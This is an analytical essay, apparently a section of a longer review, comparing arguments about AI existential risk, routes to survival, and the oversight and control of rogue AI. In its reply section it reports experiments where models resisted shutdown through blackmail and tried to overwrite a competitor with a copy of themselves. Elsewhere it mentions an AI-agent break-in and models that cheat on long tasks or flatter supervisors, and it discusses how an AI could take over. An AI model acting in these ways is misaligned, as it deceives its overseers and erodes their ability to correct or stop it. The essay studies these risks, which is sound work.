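Karnofsky's technical hopes depend partly on how developers train AI. A model trained first on huge amounts of human writing might gain an ordinary understanding of what its supervisor wants. A little more training could then be enough to make it act on that understanding, especially if basic checks made it hard to benefit from fooling the supervisor. He worried more about training that rewards a model for the final result of a long task, because people may not notice cheating along the way.

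In 2023 the most capable models had received very little of this second kind of training, and Karnofsky guessed that they would get more. Developers have since used more of it. A commenter in the 2026 discussion quotes Amodei as saying that training by trial and reward had begun with tasks such as mathematics competitions and was spreading to many others. This is consistent with Karnofsky's guess, but it means that one of the lucky circumstances he described has become less favourable.

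He also mentions several precautions that might work without a breakthrough, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous and rewarding them when human judges find their arguments sound. He admits it's easy to name ways these could fail. A reader of *Success without dignity* doubted that people would muddle through, because they had not done so with other technologies. Social media companies made few efforts to prevent harm to society, and the food industry did little about obesity. These are good examples of companies neglecting side effects, but neither harm threatened the people running the companies as a rogue AI would.

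### A single leading project

Soares would accept either a single project with a long lead, or caution and friendliness among all the organisations able to build AGI. These call for almost opposite policies, because a long lead requires secrecy, while cooperation requires rivals to share enough information to trust each other.

The DeepMind researchers disagreed about how likely cooperation was. One thought that a worldwide agreement not to build AGI would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western laboratories seemed feasible and might be enough to end the acute danger or at least gain time. Another considered a global agreement unlikely but noted that extreme circumstances can produce extreme political changes. The person who ran the survey later wrote that they were somewhat more optimistic, after a year in which many more people had publicly recognised the risks.

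Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leading groups only delays the danger. This is a strong objection to relying on restraint alone, but it applies equally to relying on a lead, because a project that is two years ahead has only two years before others catch up, unless it uses that time to change what everyone else can do.

In Karnofsky's picture, no project has to stay ahead indefinitely. If aligning systems of about human ability takes little extra effort, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People could then use the aligned systems to enforce safety standards, improve alignment methods and repair security flaws. A leading government or group of companies could make this easier, but the plan doesn't depend on having one.

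Karnofsky considers three objections. AI could become far more capable than its supervisors before people have any aligned human-level systems. Even human-level systems might develop ambitious goals of their own. Misaligned systems might also win even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them, because attacking is easier than defending. He finds all three plausible but thinks each is less than 50% likely.

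Any one of these objections could defeat his plan, so that is less reassuring than it sounds. If the three objections were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all were wrong would be about 22%. At 20% each, it would be about 51%. Both results are consistent with his claim that humanity has more than a 10% chance with minimal effort, but he has replaced the need for a leading project with other requirements.

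### Would an early rogue AI win?

All these disputes assume that people would lose to the first sufficiently capable misaligned AI, an assumption titotal criticised Soares for never stating. Besides giving the example of the program AlphaGo Zero, Bensinger replied that human thinking has obvious limits. People can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second, for example. He thought a mind that could hold a hundred mathematical structures in view at once might easily discover whole fields of science that people have missed. He also guessed that the world already had more than enough computing power to run AGI. He asked titotal whether these points were enough to show that at least one early AGI could defeat humanity.

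Bensinger used "early" to describe an AGI built within five years of when people first start building systems able to do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science. That is a long time in AI development. A system from the fifth year might easily defeat the people of today, but it would face people who had been using powerful AI for several years. His points support the claim that AI can become much cleverer than people, but they don't show which side would win if the defenders had AI too.

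The experts who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly accept his claim about superintelligence. It was among the claims the DeepMind team agreed with most, although one member noted that it depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently high". Christiano gives people very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems are running somewhere. But he thinks such a system is very unlikely to appear in a world otherwise like ours. He expects that before any AI could invent tiny machines that kill everyone, other systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human technology.

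Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about what a rogue AI would need to take over. Carlsmith found takeover stories less convincing without advanced biotechnology, microscopic machines or an unlimited ability to hack computers. Persuasion, ordinary economic growth and the seizure of existing weapons seemed less decisive to him. Soares thought the more exotic methods would easily be enough, and he added direct manipulation of human minds and undiscovered physics to the list.

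They also disagreed about whether these abilities would arrive suddenly. Soares argued that an AI system that gets 90% of the way to designing a working microscopic machine doesn't get 90% of the machine's effect. Carlsmith pointed out that the first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took years to build one that could cross the Atlantic. If dangerous abilities develop as flight did, people will probably meet weak rogue systems before strong ones. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is an example of a failure that people survived and studied, though the agents were not trying to take over the world.

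People can lose to a rogue AI only if some AI system also has badly misaligned goals. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will have such goals by default. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. On this view, careful alignment work is a valuable precaution that might turn out to have been unnecessary.

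Doubts about rogue AI do not make the other conditions unnecessary. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would provide, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible. Someone persuaded by titotal therefore has reason to worry less about a single failure of alignment, but not about misuse or war.

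### Conditions stated without argument

One critic of Soares said his post probably stated well what he thinks must happen but didn't argue for it, so readers could only ask themselves whether each item sounded plausible. The critic doubted, for example, that the American government's poor response to COVID was the right evidence about AI, because the Department of Defense seemed much more competent and more likely to handle a threat from AGI.

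Another reader complained that Soares had left out ways for things to go well, such as a warning shot followed by a huge effort, slow progress in AI, or AGI arriving later than he expects. Bensinger answered that the post was mainly for people who knew MIRI was pessimistic but couldn't understand why it called the risk disjunctive. This is a fair defence of the post as an explanation of Soares's views, but the list offers little help to a reader who is unsure whether humanity needs all fifteen or so conditions.

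Yudkowsky's opponents have a similar problem. Christiano admits that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. The DeepMind researchers often agreed with one of Yudkowsky's claims as written but disagreed about how much danger it implied. They concluded that they should have collected separate scores for whether each item was true and how much it mattered. The person who ran the survey later hoped that other groups would try this, but apparently none had. An expert's agreement with an item on a list is therefore weak evidence that the expert thinks humanity's survival depends on it.

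## Are there several routes to survival, any one of which would be enough?

Humanity could fail to meet many of the conditions on Soares's list and still survive if it has several separate ways to escape destruction by AI. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They begin with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could be false in two main ways, and the paper calls each of the four resulting possibilities a "survival story".

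- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy people.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

In Cappelen and colleagues' account, humanity survives if any one of four routes fully succeeds, and is destroyed only if all four fail. They compare this to the Swiss cheese model, a standard one in accident prevention, in which each safety measure is a slice with some holes and an accident happens only if there is a way through every slice. Lintz's model of three pillars differs in that partial successes add up.

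Humanity survives, in their sense, if it avoids extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It would still count as surviving if AI systems held political power but left people largely free in their personal lives. It also has to survive for a few thousand years, far longer than the period up to 2070 that Carlsmith considered.

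### From four chances to one

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each of the four stories is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply those probabilities. They show what several imaginary people would conclude from different numbers, without settling on one set themselves.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
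| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Most hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The person most hopeful about a ban, for example, thinks there is a 95% chance that no technical barrier appears. If none does, they see a 70% chance that no ban holds, then an 80% chance that alignment fails, and then a 90% chance that oversight fails. The chance that all four routes fail is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%.

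Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the risk below 5%, this person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. That confidence is strong but not absurd, since a 60% chance that alignment works and a 40% chance that oversight works if alignment fails give a combined 76%.

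*What are the odds?*, Marco Grossi's commentary on the paper, argues that even the moderate optimist is too hopeful about oversight. People would probably use AI to watch over AI, which works only if some AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success depends on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If a third of oversight's 50% chance depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the risk is about 10.4%.

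This criticism doesn't apply to the formula, which already uses the probability of oversight given that alignment has failed. Grossi's example shows how easily people instead give a figure that fits a world where things have gone better, which is one of the errors in the multiple-stage fallacy.

### What each route requires

A technical plateau requires the least from people, but it must be severe enough to rule out both AI that could destroy humanity by itself and AI that a terrorist group could use to do so. Neither may require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be dangerous enough. Some researchers think that developers will run out of training data or need a fundamentally new design. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might hold AI back for decades, but that their question is about survival over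 millennia.

A ban has to last just as long. Governments could forbid only systems more capable than today's, but that boundary is unclear. They could also forbid machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. Whichever they chose, they would have to agree that the danger is real, give up enormous benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. A ban would also be harder to impose once their economies depended on AI.

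Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the likelier ways to get a ban. But small accidents persuade few people, and large ones are less likely. To lead to a ban, the accident must also clearly be the AI system's fault and must not seem fixable by a small change to the system. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but none of the precedents they mention has held a technology back for a thousand years.

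Alignment in this model has a weaker meaning than usual: AI systems must have no reason to destroy people, but they don't have to be good or even obedient. They might care only about abstract mathematics, for example, or leave for outer space. But even systems with no interest in people would need energy and materials that people also want, and might resist attempts to control them. If a system left Earth, its makers would have nothing to sell, so they would build another that stayed. Each new generation of AI would also have to be harmless.

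Oversight has to be almost perfect, because each safeguard relies on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Even with only a 0.1% chance of disastrous failure each year, oversight would have just a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI could help to improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when AI's abilities improve faster than the safeguards do. They also expect developers who have made a system safe to cite that success as a reason to build a more powerful one.

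These objections are much stronger over millennia than over a century. A ban that lasted 80 years would be a failure by the paper's standard, but a great success for most people alive today. The yearly risk might also fall as people learned to manage AI, and the total risk could then stay small however long they lived with it. The prospect of repeated dangerous periods is a reason to doubt this, but it doesn't show that the risk could never fall permanently.

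Pursuing one route can also block another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safeguards and destroys humanity. They want safety advocates to be ready to use any accident that happens to build support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should allow accidents.

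Grossi describes a scenario in which governments try to stop AI research after a warning shot and funding dries up, but AI slowly becomes powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then, people's methods of control are out of date, so the failed ban has made oversight less likely to work. MIRI hopes a halt would have the opposite effect by giving alignment researchers more time. Much depends on whether safety research could continue during the ban.

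### Does conflict with AI lead to destruction?

Several philosophers published replies to the paper. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that the paper moves too quickly from AI systems being in conflict with humanity to their destroying it. Countries have conflicting goals and plan far ahead, yet this alone is little reason to think they will destroy humanity. Power is useful for nearly any goal, but that doesn't mean an AI system would always seek more of it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but pursuing more is not always in his interest. Svarc says the case for doom needs the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is an AI system's best option even if doing so destroys humanity.

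He also finds the evidence against current alignment methods thin. In one of the cited examples, a model asked to work out a sum first asks an unnecessary question. The researchers who collected such examples had designed many of them to show the problem, and warned that they are little evidence of how common it is. Cappelen and colleagues also cite a list of almost 100 alignment failures, but about half of these are older than the training method the group was criticising.

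In their published response, Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this. They say they meant to show only that nobody should be extremely confident alignment will succeed, not that it will fail. They add that countries are often peaceful because each can hurt the others, while people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They also cite newer experiments in which one model planned to overwrite a competitor with a copy of itself and another attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

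Svarc is right that the original paper doesn't explain why conflict would end in destruction. But the paper's conclusion requires only a moderate chance that alignment fails, and his objections don't rule that out. The newer experiments are better evidence than the unnecessary question, but they show only what models attempt in tests, not what a far more capable system would achieve.

### Has the paper missed any routes?

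Leonard Dung proposes a fifth route, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add it. Suppose any superintelligence has a 40% chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving. With many, about 40% will be aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, humanity might survive with about 40% of the world's resources. This advantage could disappear if the systems fought, if the aligned ones were weaker, or if a single misaligned one could easily kill everyone.

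Dung also points out that if the paper has missed a route to survival, its estimates of risk are too high, so they are upper limits. Cappelen and colleagues agree but doubt that the error is large. They compare their list of routes to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list is never complete, but it usually includes the true reason.

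Grossi is less confident that anyone can judge this. If the moderate optimist adds one unknown route with a 50% chance of working, the risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. With four such routes, it falls to 0.4%. These figures are a good reason to avoid false precision, but it is hard to justify giving a 50% chance to a route that nobody can describe. There may also be unknown ways to fail.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest building on public anger about lost jobs as another way to get a ban. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such anger has usually delayed technology without stopping it. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in one country also have little influence over AI policy in another.

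### When one success is not enough

Vredenburgh (2025) most directly challenges the claim that any one route is enough, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*. She uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. If many ordinary AI systems gradually make society fragile, a technical plateau doesn't save humanity, because the harm comes from AI that people already have.

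She compares this to a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades, and as long as they could borrow from one another, no failure was bad enough to bring stricter rules. Society might likewise come close to collapse before any AI accident was alarming enough to cause a ban. She therefore wants tests of how well whole systems would withstand a shock, like the stress tests central banks now use.

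Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over several centuries, that would not count as a technical plateau, because the AI was evidently powerful enough to destroy humanity. This definition keeps the model consistent but makes its first route to survival harder to achieve, because AI would have to stop improving before it could do serious harm, even slowly and in combination with other systems.

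Vredenburgh also doubts that careful reasoning would lead governments to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new AI system adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits, so a government that judges one decision at a time will keep approving systems that it might refuse if it judged all the decisions together. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but answer that each year of development makes later development more likely, so a government that reasoned well would count those later risks too.

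Waiting for an accident raises a moral problem. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who leaves safety rules weak in the hope that a disaster will create support for a ban. Many people would say that this regulator uses the victims merely as a means. If regulators refuse to leave the rules weak, she says, humanity's survival depends largely on luck. Cappelen and colleagues say they want to use accidents, not cause them, but the ban would still depend on an accident of the right size.

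### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same structure, with five routes, to reach the 2.6% estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms objects to all five.

| Way to escape | Blogger's chance, if the earlier ones fail | Harms's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | This includes a worldwide ban, which is what MIRI wants |
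| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | Current models seem friendly because they are too weak to do real harm |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | Many of the reasons for hope already counted towards ordinary training |
| Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | Too many things have to go right |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | A superintelligence could get money, allies and laboratories |

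Harms breaks the fourth route into five requirements. An AI system must do something frightening, people must notice, they must join forces against it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%, well below the blogger's 60%. Harms thinks governments are more likely to shut down civilian projects and race each other with state-controlled ones.

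Putting 33% into the blogger's calculation raises the risk from 2.6% to only about 4.4%. The 33% figure may be too low, because Harms's five steps are linked. People frightened enough to unite against an AI system would be more willing to keep a ban in place.

Alignment makes much more difference. The blogger's second and third routes together give a 91% chance that some method works. Lowering this to 30% would raise the total risk to about 20% with every other figure unchanged. Harms says no existing AI is aligned, and that training on human approval teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear. He says a model trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. A commenter replied that an AI system only has to behave well in its role and avoid irreversible mistakes, not solve all of ethics.

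They also disagree about how to count a ban. The blogger treats the chance of one as a reason to lower the estimate of doom, while Harms says it shows that the technology is dangerous enough to ban. Both can be right, because the blogger is estimating what will happen and Harms is asking what would happen if people went ahead with the technology. But using the low estimate to argue against a ban would be circular, since the estimate is low partly because people might impose one.

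Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. He gives no probability for either, but says that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% if superintelligence is built is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's figures imply about 2.9% for misaligned AI. Harms would also count the blogger's 8% for misuse, which brings the total to more than 10%, above his 5% threshold.

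According to Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The blogger and Harms disagree about all three, and rearranging the stages would not settle any of them.

### Recovery after a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, adds a route to survival that the four stories leave out, in which people live through a catastrophe and recover. Even an unprecedented disaster might not kill everyone, because people live in many places and conditions, and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain both why nobody would stop the disaster and why the survivors could not recover. The analysis gives no probability of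 survival.

People who gradually lose power by handing many decisions to AI have not permanently lost control if they can still take those decisions back. To do that, they need to keep the legal right to do so, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions able to make the change.

People can make recovery more likely by preparing for it. But the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so a disaster that gets past prevention could also weaken recovery. Recovery would also be much harder if a hostile superintelligence were still active. According to the analysis, blocking one path to catastrophe doesn't show that humanity is safe from the others.

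### Does any route work by itself?

A technical plateau comes closest to being enough on its own. If AI stopped improving early enough, people would be protected even if they governed badly and never learned to align AI systems. The routes that depend on human effort all need several things to go right.

- A ban needs governments to believe in the danger, enforce the rules everywhere and keep doing so for generations.
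- Alignment needs a method that works, developers who all use it, and some way to stop people from ordering an obedient system to kill.
- Oversight needs reliable detection, a reliable way to shut systems down, and developers who don't keep building systems that outgrow both.

Having several routes helps a great deal, even when each has demanding requirements. Suppose each of these three routes has three requirements, and each requirement has an independent 60% chance of holding. Each route then has about a 22% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is about 52%. If humanity needed all nine requirements to hold, its chance would be about 1%.

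However, all three routes seem to need some control over reckless developers, who could break a ban, ignore an alignment method or hide a system from inspectors. If the routes share one of their three requirements, the chance of survival falls from 52% to 44%. Adding more routes with that requirement could never raise it above 60%, the chance of meeting the shared requirement. Dung's fifth route might avoid this problem, because aligned systems could contain a dangerous one after its release, but only if defence is strong enough against attack.

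Soares's long list is therefore too strict as a set of requirements for survival, although nearly every route may require some of its items. A good future would also require preventing tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values, whichever route humanity took to survive. A ban, for example, could keep humanity alive under a worldwide dictatorship, and in one version of the alignment story AI systems run the world's government.
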